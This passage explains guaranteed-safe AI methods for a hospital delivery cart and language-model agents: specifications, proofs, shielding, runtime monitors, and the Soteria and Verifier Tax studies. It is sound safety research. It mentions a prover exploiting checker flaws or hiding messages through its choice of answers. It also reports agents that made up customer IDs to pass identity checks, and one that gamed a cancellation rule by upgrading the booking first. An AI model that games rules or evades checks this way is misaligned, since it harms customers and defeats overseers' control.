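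Strict specifications can also leave an agent with no acceptable action. In an online comment, Dalrymple called this paralysis "the most likely failure mode". He thought people could avoid it for some valuable tasks, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly changing existing structures. The robots would speak to people only from a highly structured script. He conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the acute risk period.

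### Problems with exactly one right answer

Dalrymple's ranked tiebreakers are meant to leave the AI only one acceptable answer. The second tiebreaker applies only to answers that tie on the first, and so on down the list. Without tiebreakers, if a million designs for a protective mask were acceptable, the AI's choice among them could carry a hidden message of about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

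Ammann points out in a reply to critics that the AI then controls at most one bit, which is whether to answer. (Over a thousand problems, though, it could still send a message by choosing which ones to decline.) If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

The list can easily leave two designs tied by accident. A lopsided mask and its mirror image are equally smooth, light and cheap, so the list needs a criterion that distinguishes left from right. The proof is also harder than usual, because it has to rule out every other design.

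This idea partly conflicts with the wish to relieve the pressure to optimise. A specification that is easy to satisfy leaves the agent free to choose among designs, and fifty tiebreakers remove that freedom by requiring the most extreme design on one criterion after another. The hospital could reduce the danger by making every safety requirement a fixed limit and using the tiebreakers only for things that don't matter, but it would have to know which things those are.

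A sceptic commenting on Ammann's reply asked what fraction of economically valuable work such problems make up. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple guessed 5 to 12 percent of GDP but didn't explain how he arrived at that range. He called it "a lot" but far less than unrestricted AI could offer.

### Finding out what people want

In the Open Agency Architecture, the AI elicitors would help people formalise their wishes. Kolly and Segerie explain that most of these wishes would describe things to avoid, because the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, not to capture everything people value. Others would describe what the system should accomplish.

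The elicitors look for trajectories that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would reject. They might find one in which the cart delivers antibiotics on time by driving past sleeping patients with its light flashing. The specification then needs a new rule about the light. The night nurse may want it on for safety while the patients want it off, and nobody can settle that disagreement by going to look, as they could with a dispute about a fire door.

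Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For example, if one candidate forbids the light at night and another only limits its brightness, the elicitor would ask about a night trip with a dim light. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, four questions are enough to choose among sixteen.

People also need to see what their numbers imply. With three shifts a day, a collision risk of 0.01 per shift allows about 11 collisions a year, even though the limit sounds strict. Patients, porters and managers may disagree about whether that is acceptable. Ammann's thesis lists combining such preferences fairly as an open problem and suggests drawing on the study of voting and bargaining.

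### Whether people can check the result

In experiments, people misjudged short sets of rules for a robot game, which suggests that a long specification will be hard to check. A commenter on davidad's 2022 proposal asked why people shouldn't rely directly on their informal judgement, since they would need it to approve the specification anyway.

Davidad replied that informal judgement is inconsistent too, between people and within one person. He wanted a specification that limits the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He compared this to the law, where defining forbidden acts increasingly formally has helped reduce those acts.

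The comparison with law is only partly reassuring, because a judge can consider a law's purpose when it has a gap, but a verifier applies the specification exactly as written.

Ammann adds that a specification needs to cover only one context, that AI can search it for surprising implications, and that outsiders can at least read it. It is harder to tell how a written list of principles affects a chatbot trained on it. Ammann doesn't propose the method for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify what is safe to say. One sceptic asked how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Ammann would not let people interact directly with an AI that could do this, and would use only its verified answers.

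Keeping the specification short helps less than it seems to. The cart's first requirement fits on one line, but a reviewer who approves it also approves the definition of "collision", including whether contact with the back of the cart counts.

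## Proving that a plan meets the specification

Once the hospital has a world model and a specification, it needs a proof that the cart's plan complies. An untrusted AI system can search for both the plan and the proof, as long as a small, trusted program checks the proof. The difficulty of proving compliance depends mostly on the model. If the model uses only yes-or-no facts, a program can check a plan almost instantly, but proofs about motion, neural networks or whole years of operation can be very hard to find.

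### Searching and checking

A formal proof is easier to check than to find, just as finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, while the checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones under a fixed list of rules. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code. People then have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but they don't have to understand the agent or read the proof.

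Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because if the model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a verified checker. That may be too confident when the prover is a very capable AI, because training it to get proofs accepted could also teach it to exploit flaws in the checker. The fuzzing experiment on the Lean compression library found a bug in software that every Lean proof relies on. Running several independently written checkers reduces this risk.

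A gatekeeper that requires a proof will sometimes block good plans, because the search for a proof can fail even when the plan is safe.

### Plans made of yes-or-no facts

A validator for PDDL plans starts with a list of the facts that are initially true. For each action, it confirms that the preconditions are on the list, deletes the facts that the action makes false, and adds the ones it makes true. At the end, it checks that the goal is on the list. It can also check a safety rule after every step. If the plan left out the step that loads the medicine, the validator would reject it at the unloading step, because "medicine on board" wouldn't be on the list.

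Someone still has to turn the validated plan into a program that drives the cart, and this translation can introduce errors. Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, make the plan itself a program, with a *type* that states what it achieves. Types are the labels that let a programming language reject an attempt to multiply a number by a name. Here, a plan's type has the form

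initial facts ⇝ goal facts.

In one example, a robot has to stack block a on block b and block b on block c, starting with all three on a table. The plan is to pick up b, put it on c, pick up a, and put it on b. To pick up b, the robot needs an empty hand, and b must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Agda, a language for programs and proofs, confirms that the starting facts include these conditions. It then records that the robot is holding b, leaves the facts about the other blocks unchanged, and checks the rest of the plan in the same way. If the plan had the robot pick up a while still holding b, the program wouldn't pass the type check.

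Schwaab and colleagues also used Agda to prove that their rules are sound, so a plan with the right type reaches the goal in the model. But the language makes the closed-world assumption and can't express "or". It also treats the outcome of every action as certain, so it can't be used to bound the risk of a collision.

### Bounding the cart's risk

Programs that check Markov models usually work backwards from the end of the plan. Let r_k be the highest possible probability of a collision when the cart has k corridor trips left. With no trips left, r₀ = 0. Otherwise

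r_k = max [ p + (1 − p) r_(k−1) ], over all p from 0.001 to 0.004.

The cart either collides on the next trip or survives it and faces the remaining ones. The maximum always occurs at p = 0.004, so three trips have a worst-case risk of 1 − 0.996³, or about 0.012, which exceeds the 0.01 that the specification allows per shift.

| Corridor trips | Risk at the lowest rate (0.001) | Risk at the midpoint (0.0025) | Risk at the highest rate (0.004) |
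|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 0.0080 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0075 | 0.0120 |

Two trips pass at every rate in the range. A verifier that used the midpoint would also approve three trips, although three trips fail at a rate of 0.004 and the hospital has no evidence against that rate. To justify a third trip, the hospital would have to show that the rate is at most about 0.0033.

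A policy for three trips might send the cart by the lift if it is working and by the corridor otherwise. Nobody knows how often the lift breaks down, so the verifier has to assume it could be out on every trip, and the worst-case risk is again 0.012. The cart could instead count its corridor trips and, after the second, wait for the lift. This reduces the worst-case risk to 0.008, but the model's state has to include the count (0, 1 or 2), which increases the number of states from 12 to 36. The policy also can't guarantee delivery, because the third delivery never arrives if the lift stays out.

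If the hospital could show that the chance of finding the lift out of order is never more than 10 percent, each trip would have a collision risk of at most 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004. The risk over three trips would then be at most about 0.0012, well within the limit.

### Bounds instead of predictions

These calculations illustrate Dalrymple's point on The Cognitive Revolution that a world model can support proofs without simulating the future. The hospital can prove that the risk of two trips is below 0.01 even though it can't predict when the lift will break down or whether a visitor will step out of a doorway. A simulator that used the midpoint rate could mislead the hospital by making a shift with three trips look acceptable, since about 7 or 8 of every 1,000 such shifts it simulated would include a collision.

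Simulation is still useful for finding good plans. A *rollout* is a simulated run of a plan or policy. In a *pessimised* rollout, the simulator picks whatever is worst for the plan whenever the model leaves something open. For the cart, it would keep the lift out of order and set the corridor's collision rate to 0.004. In the Open Agency Architecture, the system that searches for policies would learn from such pessimistic forecasts.

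The essay *Safety cases for Pessimism* applies a similar idea to learned models. A separate system, the adversary, proposes a world model, and the agent judges its actions by how well they turn out in that model. The more freedom the adversary has to propose models with bad outcomes, the more pessimistic the agent becomes. For example, if the training data consistently shows that lying is punished, the adversary can propose a model in which lying always leads to the worst result.

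An adversary can miss the worst case, though, so a pessimised rollout can show that a plan is bad but can't prove that it is good. A proof needs an upper bound that covers every case, and one way to get it is *branch and bound*.

Suppose the lift works with the same unknown probability q on every trip, independently of what happened before. The cart gets stranded on the ward if the lift works on the way up and fails on the way back, which has probability q(1 − q). The hospital wants to prove that this probability is at most 0.4.

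1. The tool first considers all values of q at once. Both q and 1 − q are at most 1, so their product is at most 1. This bound is too weak.
2. It splits the range at 0.5. In the lower half, q is at most 0.5 and 1 − q is at most 1, so the product is at most 0.5. The upper half gives the same bound.
3. It splits each half again. Between 0 and 0.25, the product is at most 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it is at most 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The upper half is a mirror image, so the proof is complete.

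If q could change between trips, the lift might always work on the way up and always fail on the way back, and the only valid bound would be 1. Branch and bound can prove a tighter bound by using the fact that many steps share one unknown, but it may need many pieces. The true maximum here is 0.25, and proving a bound of 0.26 takes pieces about 0.02 wide near the middle. With ten unknowns and 50 pieces for each, there could be almost 10¹⁷ combinations.

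### Removing unsafe actions in advance

In *shielding*, a verifier calculates which actions are acceptable in each state and removes the rest before the agent chooses, instead of checking one finished plan. The agent can then learn by trial and error among the remaining actions, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how well it learns.

The shield has to account for more than the next step. For example, with 40 points of battery charge, the cart can reach the ward but can't get back to recharge. The verifier works backwards from an empty battery and determines that the shield must stop the cart from leaving the pharmacy with less than the 60 points it needs for a return trip.

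Limits on probability are harder to enforce because the shield has to keep a risk budget for the whole shift and deduct each trip's risk from it. If the shield instead allowed any trip whose own risk was at most 0.01, it would allow every corridor trip, since each has a worst-case risk of 0.004. After ten trips, the total worst-case risk would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 0.039. The per-trip rule misses this because it ignores the risks the cart has already survived.

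A shield that is too cautious can leave the agent with no allowed actions. Computing an exact shield also requires the verifier to cover every state the agent might reach, which is much more work than checking a single plan.

### Certificates for motion and chance

A braking cart passes through infinitely many positions and speeds, so no verifier can list them. A verifier can instead use a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to each state. The number is negative in every starting state, zero or more in every bad state, and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, the system can't reach a bad state.

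Let v be the cart's speed in metres per second and g the gap in metres between it and a visitor who is standing still. The cart brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/4 metres to stop. Take

B = v²/4 − g,

which is the stopping distance minus the gap. While the cart brakes, the stopping distance and the gap both shrink at the rate v, so B stays constant. At the moment of contact, the gap would be zero and B would be at least zero. So if B is negative when the brakes engage, the cart never touches the visitor. This proof covers every speed and distance without calculating a single trajectory.

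When chance is involved, the corresponding tool is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. If a supermartingale V is never negative and is at least 1 in every bad state, then the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most V's starting value.

For the cart, let V be 1 after a collision and 0.004k when k corridor trips remain. After the next trip, the expected value of V is

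p + (1 − p) × 0.004(k − 1) ≤ 0.004 + 0.004(k − 1) = 0.004k,

so V meets the conditions. The certificate gives bounds of 0.008 for two trips and 0.012 for three, very slightly above the exact worst-case values. A person can check it in one line, and it works for any number of trips.

Such a function is too hard to guess for a complicated machine, but a neural network can learn one. A training program adjusts the network until the conditions hold at many sample states. A verifier then searches for states where they fail, often by branch and bound, and any it finds become new training examples. The guarantee comes from the verifier, because a function that meets the conditions at every sample could still fail between them. In her thesis, Ammann calls neural certificates promising for cases where writing one by hand is hopeless but training one is feasible. She wants the programme's tools to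 store each certificate with its model, along with any counterexamples from failed attempts.

### Proofs about separate parts

Three components with 1,000 states each have a billion states in combination. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combined model, but the hospital must then add up the chances that the separate guarantees fail.

The corridor's worst-case rate of 0.004 holds only if the brakes work. If the brakes are proven to fail on at most one trip in 10,000, the combined risk is at most 0.0041 per trip and 0.0082 for two trips, which is still within the limit. If they are proven only to fail on at most one trip in 500, the bound for two trips is 0.012 and the plan no longer passes. Adding the risks is valid whether or not the failures are independent.

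The hospital can also divide a proof by time. It might give each half of the shift a limit of 0.005, which allows one corridor trip. The two proofs are then separate and simpler, but they rule out a plan that makes both trips in the morning, even though that plan would meet the original limit.

Some parts of a system, such as the software that recognises visitors in camera images, have no specification to be checked against. Dalrymple and colleagues describe techniques, developed by their co-author Sanjit Seshia and others, that divide a system into parts automatically and work out what each part must guarantee for the whole to be safe.

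### Weaker guarantees

When a proof is out of reach, a verifier may still provide something useful. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

- Level 0: There is no quantitative guarantee.
- Level 1: People run whatever tests they think of.
- Level 2: People run a standard set of tests, so they can compare systems.
- Level 3: A program generates tests by filling in a template at random.
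- Level 4: A fuzzing tool chooses new inputs based on how the system responded to earlier ones.
- Level 5: The fuzzing tool also uses the system's internal states.
- Level 6: A probabilistic method would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever.
- Level 7: The method has the same long-run coverage but starts where problems seem most likely.
- Level 8: A formula also gives how much the method has left uncovered after a limited time.
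- Level 9: The verifier provides an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct, relative to the model.
- Level 10: The proof of that bound is also short enough for people to read and check.

The backward calculation for the cart is at level 9, and the one-line certificate is probably at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues say that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people can rely on the checker. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes guarantees that hold only as computation grows without limit, as at levels 6 and 7. These guarantees are much weaker in practice, since the one dangerous input might be the last one the method tries.

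Another weakness arises when nobody knows which model is true. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues derived bounds on the probability of harm in this case. The idea is to judge an action by the plausible model that predicts the highest probability of harm, rather than by the average of all the models.

Suppose a new shortcut has a collision risk per trip of 0.001, 0.02 or 0.3 under three theories that start out equally likely. After 20 trips without a collision, the theories' probabilities are about 59 percent, 40 percent and 0.05 percent. The average risk is then about 0.009, which would meet a limit of 0.01 per trip.

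We can get a cautious bound on the risk by discarding theories that the evidence has made improbable. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in twenty. (The proof applies the supermartingale inequality to 1 divided by that probability.) So with 95 percent confidence, we can discard any theory whose probability is below 1/3 × 1/20, or about 1.7 percent. This eliminates the worst theory but leaves the one with a risk of 0.02, so the shortcut fails the test. If the cart keeps avoiding collisions, we can discard that theory too after 213 trips, and the bound falls to 0.001.

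This bound becomes less conservative as evidence accumulates, unlike a credal set with fixed limits. But it holds only if one of the theories is true, and a realistic list of theories would be far too long to search completely.

### What a proof costs in 2026

The verification of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

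Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into theorems, each stating that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project covered 239 tests and took a few weeks. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

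Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a figure of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

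These theorems are weaker than seL4's, which show that the kernel meets its specification and not only that it doesn't crash. They also cover only single-threaded programs in a model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Even so, the cost has dropped enormously. Other groups are extending this work to more systems. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about everything a Linux process does while running a program on x86, a more widely used processor type that is harder to model. Because the proof is about the finished machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

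Recent work in mathematics shows that a person can direct an AI to write a formal proof without knowing much about the field. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) had Claude formalise a recent theorem in financial mathematics, a field in which he calls himself "quite clueless". He gave Claude little more than a link to the paper and some encouragement, and after three weeks he had a complete proof of over 100,000 lines. Claude also produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Its proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. Six checkers have accepted that proof but no human has read it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

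In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a specialised prover only on mathematics and computer science, partly so that it would know little about the outside world and have less scope to seek power. General-purpose models, trained without that restriction, are now very good at proofs. Using them makes the work cheaper, but safety then depends more on the checker and on limiting what else the prover can do.

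Proofs that are easy to produce don't help if they prove the wrong statement. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but puts little trust in a system just because someone calls it formally verified.

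### What is still hard

A model with 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, so no computer can check them one at a time. A certificate can cover them all, but only if a reasonably simple one exists and the search finds it. Ammann's thesis gives two examples where a conventional proof may be infeasible. One is showing that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and the other is showing that a complex program with many simultaneous processes behaves correctly whatever order the processes run in.

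Neural controllers are hard to verify even in a simple environment. In a common type of network, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once we fix which one each unit does, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 50 units can have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and modern networks have far more units. Branch and bound can often discard most of the combinations early, though this gets harder as networks grow. In the interview, Dalrymple proposed using a large, untrusted AI to develop small networks that each do one job. People would take a network out of the AI's container only after a proof that it meets its criteria. This seems workable for steering a cart, but less so for a job that needs broad judgement.

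Every bound on risk gets weaker as the period it covers gets longer. With two corridor trips per shift and three shifts a day, the cart makes 2,190 corridor trips a year. To keep the risk of any collision below 0.01 over a year, the risk per trip would have to be below about 4.6 in a million. Showing this from experience alone would take roughly 650,000 trips without a collision, or about 300 years. The hospital would instead need a physical reason for collisions to be so rare, such as a speed limit that always lets the cart stop in time.

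## Carrying out a verified plan

A proof that a plan is safe applies only while the agent follows the plan and the world behaves as the model allows. The hospital's cart might leave the approved route, or it might follow the route and meet a wet floor that the model doesn't include. So the hospital needs to be able to detect either problem while the plan is running and interrupt the plan safely.

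### Monitors and backup controllers

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then an automatic system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the rescue to introduce an arrangement with three parts:

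- The *main controller* does the work. It can be a pilot, a neural network or anything else that nobody has verified.
- The *monitor* watches the system's state and the main controller's commands.
- The *backup controller* takes over when a command would be unsafe. It is usually simple enough to verify.

Engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the proof, because the proof treats it as a black box.

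The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong, keeping the system in *recoverable* states, from which the backup controller can still keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

The cart needs 0.86 metres to stop, including its reaction time. If the monitor measures the gap to a visitor ten times a second, the cart can travel 0.15 metres between measurements. The monitor therefore has to brake when the gap to a stationary visitor falls below 1.01 metres. If it braked only below 0.86 metres, it might measure a gap of 0.87 metres, let the cart continue, and measure only 0.72 metres the next time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin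 that depends on how fast the state can change and how often the monitor measures it.

In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, the monitor also returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. Switching rules that engineers calculate in advance take little computation to run. But according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), their guarantees depend on accurate certificates, and restrictive certificates make them too cautious. For example, a cart whose monitor assumes that any visitor might start running would brake far more often than necessary.

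Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace a separate proof for the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

Finding a good backup is harder for some tasks than others. Braking is usually safe for a cart, unless it stops in a fire doorway. A software agent that has cancelled a passenger's flight but not yet booked the replacement can't make things safe by stopping, so it needs another way to finish the task.

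### Checking that the model still fits

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. The monitor should therefore also compare what happens with what the model allows.

Some assumptions are easy to check this way. If the cart even once takes 1.1 metres to stop at its normal speed, the limit of 0.86 metres is wrong, and the hospital should suspend every plan whose proof relies on it.

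The model's probabilities take longer to check. In the model, the collision risk on a corridor trip is at most 0.004. At that rate, there is a 33 percent chance of at least one collision in 100 trips, so a single collision is weak evidence against the model. Three collisions would be strong evidence, since the chance of that many is below 1 percent, but by then the cart would have hit three people. It is better to track a more common and less harmful event, such as a near miss. If the model's upper limit for near misses is 6 percent of trips, the chance of 15 or more in 100 trips should be less than one in a thousand, so the hospital could use that count as an alarm.

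The monitor also has to determine what happened, which is difficult in the physical world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 13 AI systems on judging whether a robot has handled an object successfully. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Checking is easier for software agents because they can often query a database to find out whether an action worked.

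### Blocking an action may not rescue the task

Many monitors for language-model agents check each *tool call* before it runs. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that cancels a booking. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, using two small open-weight models. In the strictest version, the same language model also reviewed each proposed action against the company's rules and sent bad ones back with a criticism.

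The reviewer intercepted up to 94 percent of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without breaking a rule. After the reviewer intervened, the agent completed the task at most 21 percent of the time, and almost never in complex shop tasks. In many violations, the agent made up a customer's ID to get past the identity check. The extra planning and reviewing also made the models process 2 to 2.8 times as much text.

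*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that this result refutes the assumption that blocking unsafe actions is enough to make a task safe. The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The reviewer was a small language model, and after three rejections the system let the last proposal through, so a persistent agent could still break the rules. The survey gives the finding its lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated it.

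Their survey also covers Agent-C, which steers the language model as it writes a tool call so that the call has to obey the rules. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and its task score also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Another system, ProbGuard, learns a Markov chain from an agent's past runs and warns when a violation is becoming likely. It reduced unsafe behaviour in household agents by 65 percent while they still completed 80 percent of their tasks.

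### How Soteria works

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a plan that a verifier has checked in advance. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent can return to the plan to see what to do instead.

The world model consists mainly of *tool contracts*. Each contract has a precondition, like an action in PDDL, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. The specification consists of rules about the order of tool calls and where their data comes from. For example, a refund must be based on an amount from the customer's reservation, not one the agent made up.

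The agent writes its plan as a *guarded transition system*, a diagram of states connected by tool calls, in which conditions called guards determine which branch to take. He and colleagues give the example of a plan to cancel an airline reservation:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

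This looks sensible, but the airline also forbids cancelling a reservation if the customer has already flown part of it. The formal rule is roughly

for every call c to the cancellation tool, there is a call c′ to the flown-status tool such that c′ came before c, concerned the same reservation, and confirmed that no flight had been flown.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and adds bookkeeping used only for the proof. This includes a step counter, a log of calls to each relevant tool, and a record of which tool results each piece of data came from. Dafny then tries to prove that the rule holds at every point where the plan can end. On the branch that cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, so the proof fails. Soteria sends the failed rule back to the planner, which can retry up to eight times.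 All this happens before the agent uses any tool.

Dafny also checks that each tool call meets its precondition. If Σ is everything known at some point in the plan, g is the guard on the branch, and P is the tool's precondition, it has to prove that

Σ ∧ g ⇒ P.

Finally, it checks that the plan can't get stuck. If the branches in the example covered "24 hours or less" and "more than 25 hours", an agent with a booking made 24.5 hours ago would have no next step.

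Planners often need the same procedures, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for jobs such as cancelling and refunding. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, relying only on its contract. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the allowed retries with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. The plans were short, with a median of eight states, and Soteria doesn't accept plans with loops. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions.

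A language model then carries out the plan, but it may deviate from it. Before each tool call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and checks the record against the rules. If the agent tries to cancel before checking the flown status, the monitor blocks the call and gives the reason. The agent also sees the remaining steps of the plan, which include the missing check. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, so the monitor checks those at the end of the task.

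After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the task, because the proof relied on a contract that was wrong. This is a simple form of checking that observations still fit the model.

By default, the agent may deviate from the plan as long as it obeys the rules. For example, if the customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up even though the plan doesn't include that step. A strict mode allows only the steps in the plan.

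### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing jobs. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other guardrail systems. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking any rule. Each cell gives the best result among the four alternatives, followed by Soteria's.

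| Language model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 / 62.0 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 18.6 |

With Soteria, no agent broke a rule in any task. The alternatives complied in at most 93 percent of tasks. But the monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used for scoring, so full compliance shows that the monitor works but doesn't show whether the formulas are right.

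The scoring also makes Soteria's advantage look larger on Toolathlon. If we include tasks completed by breaking a rule, an unguarded Opus completed 30.2 percent and Soteria only 18.6 percent. The improvement in the shop is more impressive, because the unguarded Opus completed 53.5 percent of tasks, even counting those where it broke a rule, and Opus with Soteria completed 90.4 percent. The unguarded Opus often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human, whereas with a plan it made the exchange.

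He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries. The average task success rate was 50.8 percent for Soteria and 48.0 percent for AgentSpec, a monitor without a verified plan. The confidence intervals overlap, so the verified plan may have added little to task success for this model.

They then added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks:

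| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone prevented few violations, because the agents didn't always follow their plans and some plans had passed only part of the verification. Adding the monitor prevented all violations. The results don't include a monitored agent with an unverified plan, so they don't show how much verification contributes once a monitor is in place.

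Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies, which is expensive. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and there Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43 by avoiding wasted steps.

Writing the specifications took a few hours for each benchmark. A language model drafted them and people checked them clause by clause, producing 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the results, He and colleagues still found wrong or missing formulas and fixed them. An airline that used this process with real customers would discover some of these mistakes only after its agent had acted on them.

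One of their examples shows how a rule can fail to serve its purpose. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation that may not have qualified, so an unguarded agent upgraded it to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. The agent received full marks on the benchmark. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation until the agent checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But its eligibility formula accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class. By itself, the formula wouldn't stop an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and then cancelled it.

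### Errors in translation

Most of these systems use a language model to turn ordinary language into formulas, and a verifier can't check whether the formula means what the person meant. Dantas and colleagues consider this the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1 percent of the PDDL planning problems that GPT-4o wrote were valid, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

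Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested translation with a stronger model, GPT-5, in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. GPT-5 turned plans written in English into formal models, and the program NuSMV checked whether each plan reached its goal. NuSMV couldn't process 6.9 percent of the plans, and its result was right for 95.9 percent of the rest, so the method gave a correct answer for about 89 percent of all plans. When GPT-5 read the plans and judged them itself, it was right 99.6 percent of the time and took a third as long.

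The formal method did worse because GPT-5 made translation mistakes. Some of its formal models passed the check but didn't fully reflect the plan. For short plans like these, a proof about a machine-translated model may deserve less trust than the language model's direct assessment. A formal check is more useful when people have reviewed the formal model and can reuse it for many plans, as with Soteria's contracts.

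People can also review each translation. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is a planning assistant that extracts rules from a user's request and shows them in English for approval. The user sets how strictly to enforce each rule with a slider, and a model checker tests the plan. If the plan fails, the language model, GPT-4, can try twice more before the user has to adjust something.

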